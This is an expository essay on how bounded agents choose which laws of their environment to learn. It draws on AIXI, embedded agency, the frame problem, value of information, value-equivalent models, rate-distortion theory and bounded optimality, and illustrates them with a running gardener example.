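# Bounded agents and the problem of relevance: which laws of its environment an agent learns

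## Why an agent smaller than its world cannot learn all of its laws

A bounded agent has finite data, memory and computation, and is too small to hold a full model of its environment. People, animals and robots are all bounded agents. Each predicts only some of what happens around it. The problem of relevance is which regularities such an agent should use its limited resources to learn. This problem appears in artificial intelligence, philosophy of mind, economics, psychology and evolutionary biology, often under different names.

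### Laws, states and goals

A law, in the broad sense used here, is a stable relation between features of the environment that lets an agent predict one feature from others, or from its own actions. For example, it is a law that dark clouds precede rain. A state is how things stand at one moment, such as the sky being dark now. Knowing one without the other is of little use. A gardener who knows that dark clouds precede rain but works in a windowless shed cannot tell whether to water today, and neither can one who sees the clouds but has never learned the law. A glance is enough to observe the state of the sky, but that observation is out of date by evening. Learning a law takes many observations, or a teacher, but the law remains useful for as long as the relation holds.

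Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, gave the idea of a bounded agent a precise form. Their agent trades actions and observations with an environment, step by step, and the sequence so far is its history. An unbounded agent could base each action on the whole history. A bounded agent has only a finite set *S* of internal states, a starting state *s*₀, an update rule *u* and a policy π. At each step the update rule computes the new internal state from the old one, the last action and the latest observation:

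$$s_t = u(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The policy then assigns probabilities to the possible actions on the basis of *s*ₜ alone. An internal state covers everything about the agent, including its memory, its parameters and its learning rule, and the agent's size is the number of states in *S*. (The word "state" without "internal" refers to the environment.)

An agent with finitely many internal states cannot distinguish all of its possible histories. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 histories of five steps. An agent with 1,000 internal states must end up in the same state after at least two of them, and if its later experiences are also the same, it will choose its actions in the same way. Each further step multiplies the number of histories by four, while the number of internal states stays fixed. The agent cannot use a law that depends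 on a difference between histories that leave it in the same state.

For Abel and colleagues, a goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each history. They measure an agent's performance by some statistic of its future rewards, such as the long-run average. A law is then relevant to the extent that knowing it improves how well the agent can perform by its own goal. Relevance therefore depends on the goal as well as the law, so a law can be true, general and easy to learn and still have no relevance to a particular agent.

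### The unbounded ideal

An agent without limits would have no problem of relevance, since it could take every law into account. The standard theory of such an agent starts from Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that weighs every computable hypothesis about where the observations come from. Each hypothesis is a program for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the starting weights by imagining that the machine is fed a program made of coin flips. Any given program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program starts with a weight of 1 in 1,024 and a 20-bit program with about one in a million. As observations arrive, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the programs that gave them a high probability and lowers the weight of the others.

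Suppose a hypothesis *h* has starting weight *w*(*h*). The weighted mixture gives any sequence of evidence at least *w*(*h*) times the probability that *h* gives it, so the mixture's total predictive loss, measured in bits, exceeds that of *h* by at most log₂(1/*w*(*h*)). For a 20-bit program, this bound is 20 bits over all time. If some short program captures the laws behind the data, not knowing them in advance adds at most a small, fixed amount to the predictor's total loss.

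AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter devised, extends this from prediction to action. It chooses its action at step *k* by the formula

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs *q* that would produce a given sequence of observations *o* and rewards *r* on the universal machine *U*, given the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ. The square bracket holds the total reward from the present step to the final step *m*. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might send back and pick the best action at each later step. AIXI never decides which laws deserve attention, because every computable law figures in some of the programs, and the calculation excludes programs that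 don't match the observations and rewards so far.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes AIXI as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. But AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it, and it could not exist inside any of the computable environments it learns about.

### An agent inside its environment

Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this kind dualistic, and illustrate them with Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Their second character, a robot named Emmy, is an embedded agent. She lives inside the environment she is trying to change, and she is smaller than her world because she is part of it.

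An agent larger than its environment can store an exact model of it, work out the consequences of every course of action and, where it lacks knowledge, keep every possible version of the environment in mind. An embedded agent, which is part of its environment, can do none of these in any straightforward way. An exact model of its world would have to include an exact model of the agent itself, which would be as big as the agent and leave no room for anything else.

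Much of the theory of learning assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. This is the first assumption to fail when the agent is smaller than its world. A Bayesian agent with a short list of false hypotheses still predicts nearly as well as the best one on the list, by the same argument that gave the 20-bit bound. But Demski and Garrabrant list problems that the bound does not rule out. The agent's beliefs can oscillate forever, its probabilities can be badly calibrated, its estimates of hidden variables can be poor, and it may fail to identify causal structure. The last problem matters most for learning laws, since an agent that acts needs to know what its actions bring about. Even the existing proofs that AIXI acts well assume realizability.

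The claim that a small agent cannot learn all the laws of its world covers regularities at every level of description, which far outnumber the fundamental laws of physics. The fundamental laws may be few and short enough for a small agent to store. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent could know the true physics and the initial conditions of its universe and still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. They call this logical uncertainty. A gardener who knows the equations of fluid dynamics, for example, may still not know whether the clouds over her plot mean rain. Embedded agents therefore need what Demski and Garrabrant call high-level models, which describe the world in terms of tables and chairs, or clouds and soil.

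Computation runs out quickly even on modest amounts of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* retells an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who asked what it would take to check 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency. The answer is about 1.4 × 10⁴² checks, which would keep a very fast supercomputer busy for 20 billion years. (The entry calls these pairs of beliefs. But 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs, and the large figure matches 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways to mark each belief true or false.)

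An agent could not learn some facts even if it had more room to store them. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map the final route of a road under construction, while the builders look at the map and deliberately build a different route. No map of that road can be accurate, however large it is. The same problem arises whenever an agent's predictions affect what it is predicting, as when two people play rock-paper-scissors.

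Demski and Garrabrant argue that approximating AIXI is not enough for a real agent, because embedded agents face problems "different in kind" from the one that AIXI solves. They do not object to idealisation as such, and they use AIXI as a source of ideas. An agent could instead use hypotheses that constrain a few features of its environment and leave the rest open, but it would then have to choose which features to constrain.

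### The frame problem

Artificial intelligence researchers met a version of this difficulty in 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to express in mathematical logic what a program must know in order to plan. To prove that one person could get into conversation with another by telephone, they had to add the premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the book. In *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), McCarthy described the frame problem as that of avoiding "having to state all the fluents that don't change" when writing rules for the effects of actions. A fluent is a property that can vary between situations.

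The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, the rules don't imply that it is still blue, because neither rules out that moving an object changes its colour. The remedy is to add frame axioms, such as "moving an object leaves its colour as it was". *M* actions and *N* properties require almost *M* × *N* of these axioms, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties require close to 100,000. Frame axioms are laws by the definition above, since they are stable and support predictions, but nobody would want to learn them one by one.

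Logicians largely solved this technical problem by adopting a default rule, the common sense law of inertia. Under this rule, a property is assumed to stay the same unless there is evidence that it changed. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because in it a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Logicians therefore built "non-monotonic" logics, which allow new premises to remove old conclusions.

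Philosophers took over the name "frame problem" for a wider problem. Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, tells of a robot, R1, whose spare battery sits on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 infers that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery along, and pulls it out. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but does not infer that the bomb will come too. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot, R2D1, can label implications as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore until the bomb explodes.

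Better knowledge would not have saved these robots. Dennett supposes that R1D1 has perfect probabilities for all the detectable effects of its actions, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon as the wagon moves. The robot still has to find that probability among all the others before time runs out. He concludes that the frame problem is distinct from the problem of induction, which asks what justifies belief in a generalisation. The philosopher James Fetzer held that the frame problem is an instance of the problem of induction, and Hayes disputed this. Dennett's thought experiment seems to separate the two, at least for an agent that already has its knowledge. He thinks such an agent needs a design that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows". More axioms will not provide that design. Dennett cites Marvin Minsky's point that, in a system of logic, axioms about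 relevance leave all the unwanted theorems in place and add further theorems about their irrelevance.

Jerry Fodor called the problem of relevance "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", as seen by an engineer. He argued that no limit on what an agent considers can safely be set in advance, because anything it knows could turn out to be relevant to what it is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a robot taking a cup from a cupboard to show that relevance depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now bare where the cup stood. Judging relevance also requires knowledge of the context, which could lead to a regress.

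Fodor defined a fridgeon as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Flicking the switch then changes a property of every particle in the universe, so the rule that most actions leave most things unchanged looks false. The rule holds only for a sensible choice of properties. Anyone can invent such properties without end, and each brings its own regularities, so the laws of an environment do not form a finite list that an agent could finish learning. Some selection has to happen before learning starts, if only in the choice of vocabulary.

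Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, objects that the philosophers' worries are "merely superficially related" to the original frame problem. This seems fair as history, and the success of non-monotonic logic did little to settle the question of relevance. But a learning agent still faces the wider problem, and in a harder form than Dennett's robots do, because it has to choose among laws it does not yet know. The robots come with their knowledge installed, and Dennett remarks that AI researchers of the time felt free to set learning aside.

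### Whether limits belong in the definition of intelligence

Theorists disagree about whether to start from such limits or add them later. One common defence of starting without them compares the ideal agent to the frictionless plane in physics, a simple case that can be complicated later. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter take a position of this type in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). After reviewing dozens of definitions by psychologists and computer scientists, they settle on "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

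Several of the definitions of intelligence that Legg and Hutter reviewed mention limited resources, an addition they consider "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent has them and the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, because someone discovers a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. People also don't ordinarily judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. A rat with human abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter do call efficiency a key goal of artificial intelligence, and agents that learn quickly from little data score higher on their measure, but their definition does not consider how much computation an agent uses.

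Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, holds the opposite view. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, he defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He distinguishes insufficient resources from limited ones, pointing out in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that nearly all software has limited resources that are still sufficient for its task. A program that needs three seconds to solve a problem returns nothing after two and nothing more if the user waits longer. Such a program never works on a task for which its resources are insufficient, but an intelligent system has to cope with events it could not foresee and with goals that can arrive at any moment, each with its own deadline. Wang accepts that every theory idealises, but he objects that AIXI leaves out a defining feature of intelligence. He adds that a system with limited resources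 does not necessarily come to resemble an unlimited one as its resources grow.

The argument continued in *Special Issue “On Defining Artificial Intelligence”* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020), which published commentaries on Wang's definition, with Legg among the contributors, and a response from Wang. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of the field, adopts Wang's definition and criticizes Legg and Hutter's measure as subjective, because a suitable choice of universal Turing machine can make any software agent optimal under that measure. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so the choice of machine determines which laws count as simple. This difficulty resembles the one about fridgeons. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares the two definitions and notes that intelligence in Wang's sense does not guarantee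 success, only the fullest use of the available knowledge and resources.

The dispute matters less to the question of which laws an agent learns than its length suggests. Legg and Hutter think that limited computation "certainly seems" to be a fundamental part of reality, and if it is, every actual agent has to select which laws to learn, whatever the word "intelligence" means. Wang's remark about growing resources matters more. If he is right, one cannot find out what a bounded agent will learn by scaling down AIXI. He asserts this more than he proves it, though the failures that Demski and Garrabrant list also suggest it.

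### A gardener with three laws

A simple example is a gardener whose plot obeys three laws: clouds predict rain, leaf colour predicts whether the soil is acid, and bird calls predict insects. The laws are independent, so knowing one doesn't help with the others. Each law predicts which of two outcomes will occur, and without it the gardener can expect to guess correctly only half the time. She makes one response to each outcome, and a correct response earns a payoff that depends on what she is growing.

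| Law | Payoff when growing vegetables | Payoff when growing fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds predict rain | 4 | 4 |
| Leaf colour predicts soil acidity | 6 | 0 |
| Bird calls predict insects | 0 | 6 |

Every gardener on this plot can observe the clouds, the leaves and the birds, so two gardeners differ only in which laws they know and which crop they want. A gardener who can learn only one or two of the three laws has to choose what to leave out, and she may have to choose before she knows which crop she will grow.

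Her situation raises three questions. How useful is a law to an agent with a single goal? Which laws do limits on data, memory and computation prevent an agent from learning, however useful they would be? And which laws do agents with different goals all have reason to learn?

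## What a law is worth to an agent with a single goal

An agent with one goal can put a price on a law by comparing two expected payoffs: what it would earn by acting with the law, and what it would earn without it. The difference is the value of information. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, a philosophy dissertation on how agents with limited resources should reason, gives a formula for the expected payoff of investigating first and acting afterwards. Subtracting the payoff of acting at once leaves

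$$\mathrm{VOI}(E)=\sum_{o}P(o)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U_a\mid o]\;-\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[U_a]$$

Here *E* is the investigation, *o* is one of its possible results, and *U*ₐ is the payoff from action *a*. The agent chooses after learning the result in the first term and without learning it in the second. If the same action would be best whatever the result, the two terms are equal and the information is worth nothing.

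A vegetable grower who knows the rain law can predict from the clouds whether it will rain, so she responds correctly either way and earns 4. Without the law, either response is right half the time, so she expects to earn 2. The law is therefore worth 4 − 2 = 2 to her. In general, knowing one of her laws raises her chance of success from one half to certainty, so it is worth half the payoff.

| Law | Value when growing vegetables | Value when growing fruit |
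|---|---|---|
| Clouds predict rain | 2 | 2 |
| Leaf colour predicts soil acidity | 3 | 0 |
| Bird calls predict insects | 0 | 3 |

If each grower can learn only one law, the vegetable grower learns the soil law and the fruit grower learns the insect law. Neither learns the rain law, the only one that both could use.

The gardener leaves out the rain law only because she has limited room. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected payoff of an agent that uses it well. Icard notes exceptions, such as games where the other players know the agent has the information and change their behaviour. Outside such cases, an agent without limits may as well learn everything, and the only reason to leave a law out is the cost of learning it, which Icard subtracts from the expected payoff. If the gardener has room for only one law, the cost of learning the rain law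 includes the 3 she could have gained from the soil law.

The value of a law also depends on how well the agent can guess without it. If it rained on nine days out of ten, the gardener could assume rain every day and expect 3.6 of the possible 4, so a perfect forecast would add only 0.4.

### Models that leave out what the goal does not need

The gardener's three laws are separate, and each has its own payoff. Most learning agents instead build a single model to predict the whole environment, with the laws mixed together inside it. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) shows when a simplified model of this kind serves an agent as well as the true one.

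Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In state *s* the agent takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and finds itself in a new state *s*′ with probability *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). A model consists of *r* and *p*. To find out how good a policy π is, a planner starts with any estimate *v* of what each state is worth and improves it with the Bellman update:

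$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,S'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,A)}\big[\,r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\,\big]$$

The new estimate for *s* is the reward the agent expects now plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, where γ is a discount factor below 1. Repeating the update brings the estimate ever closer to the true value of the policy.

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions *v* if they produce the same Bellman updates for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only these policies and functions will reach the same results with either model, so it can use the one that is easier to learn or store.

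Suppose rain, acid soil and insects can each be present or absent on a plot, which makes eight states. If the gardener has two actions, a complete model needs seven probabilities for each of the 16 combinations of state and action, or 112 numbers. But insects make no difference to the vegetable grower's payoffs. If they also have no effect on rain or soil, a state is worth the same to her with or without insects, and her model only has to predict rain and soil. This takes three probabilities per combination, or 48 numbers. The other 64 can be wrong without affecting her plans.

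Grimm and colleagues prove a general bound on this freedom. With |*S*| states, |*A*| actions, *m* independent policies and *k* independent functions, the set of equivalent models has at most |*S*|(|*S*||*A*| − *mk*) dimensions. For the vegetable grower, *m* is 2 and *k* is 4, since functions that ignore insects can take only four separate values. The bound is therefore 8 × (16 − 8) = 64, the same figure as before. If *k* rises to 8, so that every feature matters, the bound falls to zero and only the true model remains.

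Grimm and colleagues prove that the usual way to fit a model, which is to make the observations as probable as possible, can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. Suppose that bird calls always predict insects, that leaf colour predicts soil acidity nine times out of ten, and that a vegetable grower's model has room for only one of these laws. The insect law removes one bit of uncertainty from each observation (a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds), while the soil law removes about half a bit. The usual method therefore picks the insect law, which is worth nothing to the grower, over the soil law, which is worth 6 × 0.9 − 3 = 2.4 despite its errors. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise criticises classical methods, which may model irrelevant parts of the environment because they ignore what the model is for.

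Grimm and colleagues argue that their principle explains the success of several programs that plan with learned models, including DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. But under their definition a model is either equivalent or not, so the definition doesn't help an agent that is too small for even the simplest equivalent model to choose among worse ones.

### How much to learn

Designers of learning agents usually decide in advance what the agent should learn, often the optimal policy. In a complex environment, the agent may be unable to learn that policy. In *Deciding What to Learn*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) let the agent compute its own learning target, one that is easier to learn and still good enough. The designer sets a single number that determines how much performance the agent may give up to have less to learn.

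In *Deciding What to Model* (2022), the learning target is a simplified model of the environment. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, explain why an agent might want one. To learn exactly how a physical system responds to its actions, an agent would have to absorb the laws of physics and motion with near-perfect accuracy. The mathematics comes from rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed to find how far a message can be compressed if some loss of detail is acceptable:

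$$\mathcal{R}(D)=\inf_{\widetilde{M}}\ \mathbb{I}(M^*;\widetilde{M})\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[d(M^*,\widetilde{M})\big]\le D$$

The agent has only probabilistic beliefs about the true environment, *M*\*, and plans with a simplified version, *M̃*. The mutual information 𝕀 is the number of bits of information that *M̃* contains about *M*\*. The distortion *d* measures what the agent loses by planning with the simplified version. In one variant, it is the square of the largest error in the estimated value of any action in any state. The agent aims for the simplification that requires the fewest bits while keeping the expected loss within a cap, *D*.

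The garden example shows how the cap on loss determines what the agent learns. Suppose the gardener knows that each sign predicts something, but not what. For example, dark clouds might predict rain or dry weather, and she considers both equally likely. Each of the three laws is then one unknown bit. Her loss is her regret, the payoff she gives up compared with knowing everything. If she grows vegetables and knows none of the laws, she gives up 2 for rain and 3 for soil, a total of 5. If the cap is 0, she needs two bits, one for rain and one for soil. If it is 2, she can drop the rain law, and if it is 5, she need not learn anything. The insect law is never part of her target, because not knowing it doesn't reduce her payoff.

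This assumes that the gardener learns each law completely or not at all. The formula also allows partial knowledge, and then she can meet a cap of 2 with fewer bits than the soil law alone requires. Her expected loss is still 2 if her belief about the soil law is right 84% of the time and her belief about the rain law is right 75% of the time, and together those beliefs contain only about 0.54 bits. A limit of one law would make her give up rain entirely, whereas under a limit on bits she learns something about both laws, and more about the one that matters more.

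For an agent that pursues such a target, Arumugam and colleagues report an upper bound on total regret over *K* episodes of *H* steps each:

$$\text{regret}\ \le\ \sqrt{\overline{\Gamma}\,K\,\mathcal{R}(D)}\;+\;2K(H+1)\sqrt{D}$$

The constant Γ̄ reflects how much reward the agent gives up to gain information. The first term is the reward lost while learning the target, and the second is the reward lost by settling for that target. A higher cap lowers the first term and raises the second. If the agent acts for four times as many episodes, the first term doubles and the second quadruples, so an agent with many episodes ahead has reason to accept a lower cap and learn more.

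This works only if the loss is measured against the true environment. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers regret relative to the learning target itself, but by that measure an agent with an empty target has zero regret, because it has nothing to learn.

Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, replace the cap with a penalty. Their agent maximises expected utility minus λ times the amount of information that passes from its beliefs to its actions. They simulated a choice between three options whose average rewards the agent believed to be about −1, 0 and 1, though it was quite uncertain about each. When λ was low, the agent explored all three options roughly in proportion to their chances of being best. As λ rose to moderate values, it stopped choosing the worst option, then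 the middle one, until it always chose the best. When λ was very high, its choices no longer reflected its beliefs about the rewards, and with further increases it picked each option equally often.

### Effects too small to consider

In the garden with a limit on bits, every law that had any value received some of the capacity. In 2014 the economist Xavier Gabaix proposed a model in which agents instead ignore small influences entirely. *Bounded Attention and Attenuated Elasticities* (2026) applies this model to shoppers and prices. Each shopper has an attention weight *m*. When *m* = 1, the shopper perceives the true price. Lower values of *m* move the perceived price towards a default, such as the usual price of similar goods.

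The agent sets *m* by weighing the loss from inattention against the cost of attention. In the simplest case, it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-m)^2\Lambda+\kappa m \quad\text{which gives}\quad m=\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\kappa}{\Lambda}\right)$$

κ is the penalty for full attention. Λ is larger when the variable fluctuates more, when the best action depends on it more strongly, and when a wrong action does more harm. If Λ is no greater than κ, the agent ignores the variable completely and treats it as fixed at its default value.

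A gardener deciding how much to water might consider heat, wind and humidity. Let Λ be 8 for heat, 4 for wind and 1 for humidity, and let the attention cost be 2. She gives heat a weight of 0.75 and wind a weight of 0.5, and she ignores humidity. A law that could help her only through humidity is then useless to her, even if she already knows it. Economists have used the same trade-off in models of whole economies. In *Coherence without Rationality at the Zero Lower Bound* (2022), for example, households and firms choose how much attention to pay by comparing its cost with the loss from paying none.

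Whether a bounded agent ignores small effects or tracks them imprecisely therefore depends on how the penalty for attention grows with the amount of attention. In Gabaix's model, the penalty for even the first bit of attention outweighs the benefit of tracking a minor variable, so the agent ignores it. When the penalty is on mutual information and the odds are even, the first small improvement in a belief adds almost no penalty, so the agent always learns something about the variable.

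### When a little information is worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first small amount of information about something can be worth nothing even when full information would be valuable. In the garden where it rains on nine days out of ten, a forecast based on the clouds might be right 80% of the time, on wet and dry days alike. When it predicts a dry day, the chance of rain is still 69%, so the gardener should prepare for rain anyway. The forecast has no value because it never changes what she does. Once it is right more than 90% of the time, she should follow it, and its value rises with its accuracy, reaching 0.4 for a perfect forecast.

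Free information never does harm, so if the first small amount adds nothing and the full amount adds something, then over some range each further amount must be worth more than the last (Chade and Schlee, 2000). An agent that learns a little of a law, sees no improvement and gives up may therefore miss a benefit it would have gained by learning more.

The result does not always hold. In the original garden, where rain and dry weather are equally likely, a forecast that is right 51% of the time is worth 0.04, because the gardener has no preference between her two responses and the slightest evidence is enough to decide between them. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains the difference. When an agent has a limited number of sensible actions, each is best over a region of beliefs. If the agent's starting belief lies well inside one of these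 regions, small changes in belief do not change its choice.

Radner and Stiglitz described an information structure by a table with the probability of each signal in each state of the world, and used a single number for how informative the table is. They assumed finitely many states and signals. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, the published version of Chade and Schlee's paper, points out that this assumption excludes most studies of how agents choose what information to acquire, and gives more general conditions. De Lara and Gilotte, in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found a condition on the information structure alone. If the signals' dependence on the state grows slowly enough as information increases from zero, the first small amount of information is worthless to every agent,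 whatever its goal. If the dependence grows faster than that, even a little information has value for some goal.

Radner and Stiglitz warned that the result depends on how one measures information, and Whitmeyer builds on this warning. He measures information by how far it is expected to move the agent's beliefs. If the agent gets the most useful signal of a given size, the first small amount of information always has positive value, provided the agent has a real decision to make. If it gets the least useful signal of that size, a small amount is worthless from almost any starting belief.

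In the rainy garden, the forecast that is right 80% of the time carries about 0.10 bits and is worth nothing. A sign that appears on one in ten dry days and never on a wet one carries only about 0.03 bits, but it is worth 0.04 on average because the gardener knows to prepare for a dry day whenever it appears. A bounded agent that can choose its signals should therefore look for rare but decisive ones, at least when it is already fairly confident about what to do.

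### The objection that relevance cannot be judged in advance

All these accounts assume knowledge that a learning agent may not have. The value-of-information formula requires the probabilities of the possible results, value equivalence requires the functions that matter for planning, and Gabaix's rule requires the size of each effect. The vegetable grower can dismiss the insect law only if she knows that insects don't affect vegetables, which is itself a law about her garden. Judging relevance also takes time and computation that she could have used for learning.

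Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, pointed out that his own theory ignores the effort of calculation. According to the theory, someone who must bet on a remote digit of π should bet on the correct digit, since it follows logically from what they already know. But working it out may take more effort than the bet is worth. Savage considered treating calculation as an act that the agent must decide on, but suspected that this would lead to "fruitless and endless regression", because the agent would have to decide whether to calculate, then whether to think about that decision, and so on.

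The need for prior knowledge is the easier difficulty to answer. The formula averages over results the agent has not yet seen, so an agent can value a law without knowing what the law is. Suppose a fruit grower thinks there is a 30% chance that bird calls predict insects and an 80% chance that clouds predict rain. Investigating the birds is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 to her and investigating the clouds is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so she should start with the clouds. Icard adds the consistency condition that the grower's present estimate of an action's payoff must equal the average of the estimates she might hold after investigating, so she can expect to change her mind but cannot know in which direction.

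Such estimates can be useful even when crude. Icard describes a program by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that plays the board game Othello and decides which lines of play to examine by estimating what each calculation is worth. Programs of this type learn their estimates from experience with easily recognised features, and the estimates routinely violate the consistency condition. The Othello program's search was still thirteen times more efficient than the standard method. However, it starts with a complete list of possible moves and a clear definition of winning. A gardener who has never considered that bird calls might mean something assigns no probability to the insect law, so prior probabilities will not help her. Formulating the problem also takes effort, which Icard says models like these leave out.

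The regress needs a different answer. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage that an agent can take account of the effort of thinking at as many levels as it likes, as long as it ignores the effort at the top level, which will usually be tiny. Icard accepts this as far as it goes, but asks when the effort at the top level really is small. He simulated agents that imagine situations, drawn at random from a small model of their world, and choose the action that does best across them. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 100, with an average deduction of 1.5 for each imagined situation. Among agents that always imagined the same number of situations, the best used two or three and averaged 67.4 over 100,000 runs. An agent that first consulted a simple rule, which set the number between 1 and 15 according to the current deduction, averaged 68.5, even though the deduction for consulting the rule was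 the same as for imagining one more situation.

Thinking a little about how much to think can therefore be worth the effort, at least in this simple case. Icard stops the regress with a monitor that makes only one choice, whether to think further or to act. It responds like a reflex to a few simple cues, such as how much is at stake, so the agent never has to deliberate about whether to use it. When the monitor triggers thought, the agent can ask itself any question, including which question to consider next, and then the monitor runs again. Icard left it to later work to test how well such agents perform, and he doesn't explain how the monitor comes to respond to the right cues.

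He also concedes that no theory of deliberation can guide an agent in every situation. Consulting a theory is a form of deliberation, and sometimes it is best not to deliberate, as when a driver approaches a fork in the road at high speed. He therefore separates using the theory to deliberate from using it to design agents and assess what they did. An observer can use the value-of-information formula to conclude that a gardener should have learned the soil law, even if the gardener could not have done the calculation.

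### Judging the whole program

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, take the designer's point of view from the start. They reject the standard of perfect rationality because finding the best action takes time, and the opportunity to act may pass first. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They argue that it is also seldom useful to require an agent to pick the best series of calculations for each decision, because choosing the calculations is often harder than the original problem.

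Their alternative, bounded optimality, applies to programs. A program *l* runs on a machine *M*, which has a certain speed and memory, and *V* is the payoff that the program can expect across a set of environments **E**. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

where ℒ_M is the set of programs that the machine can run. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, roughly 2 to the power of 67 million. At least one of them has the best expected score at tournament chess on that computer. So a real machine can always meet the standard, even if nobody knows which program would do it.

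This removes the regress, because the time a program spends judging relevance, or judging whether to judge it, already affects its total payoff, so nobody has to justify each piece of thinking separately. If the gardener has room for only one law, a program that always learns the soil law earns 8 from vegetables, compared with 7 for the rain law and 5 for the insect law. A program that calculates the value of all three laws before learning the soil law earns less than 8, because the calculation takes time. The calculation is worth including only if gardens vary so much that no fixed rule suits them all.

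Russell and Subramanian prove that bounded-optimal programs can be constructed, using the example of a machine that must read the address on each letter before the next letter arrives. The machine can run several reading procedures, each with a known running time and quality. If the deadline is fixed, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. For example, if the procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, the 5-second procedure is best for a 6-second deadline. If there is instead a fixed penalty for each second, the best program runs the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting its total time penalty.

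These proofs rely on the designer knowing how good each procedure is and how long it takes. Bounded optimality therefore answers the objection for the agent but leaves much of the problem to the designer. The vegetable grower no longer has to work out that the soil law is the one to learn, but someone must have worked it out for her, or some process must have tried many programs and kept the ones that did well. Dennett asked for a design that ignores most of what it knows. Bounded optimality lets us judge such a design by how much an agent with that design earns across the environments it will face, but it doesn't provide a general method for finding the best design.

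## How limits on data, memory and computation decide which laws can be learned

An agent may be unable to learn a law even when the law would be valuable to it. With too little data, it cannot detect laws that improve its predictions only slightly, however much memory it has. An agent with too little memory cannot keep a separate hypothesis for every way its world might be. And if an agent cannot compute fast enough, it will miss some short, exact laws that affect every observation.

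### How many observations a weak law needs

Suppose a sign lets the gardener predict rain correctly with probability ½ + *g*, when she would otherwise be right half the time. To test the sign, she makes *n* predictions and counts her successes. Even if the sign were useless, her fraction of correct predictions would typically differ from one half by about 1/(2√*n*) by chance. After 1/*g*² predictions, this chance variation has shrunk to *g*/2, half the real margin *g*, so she can begin to tell a useful sign from a useless one. A margin of 0.1 therefore takes on the order of 100 observations to detect, and a margin of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000, or 27 years of daily records. To be more certain, she needs a constant multiple of these numbers.

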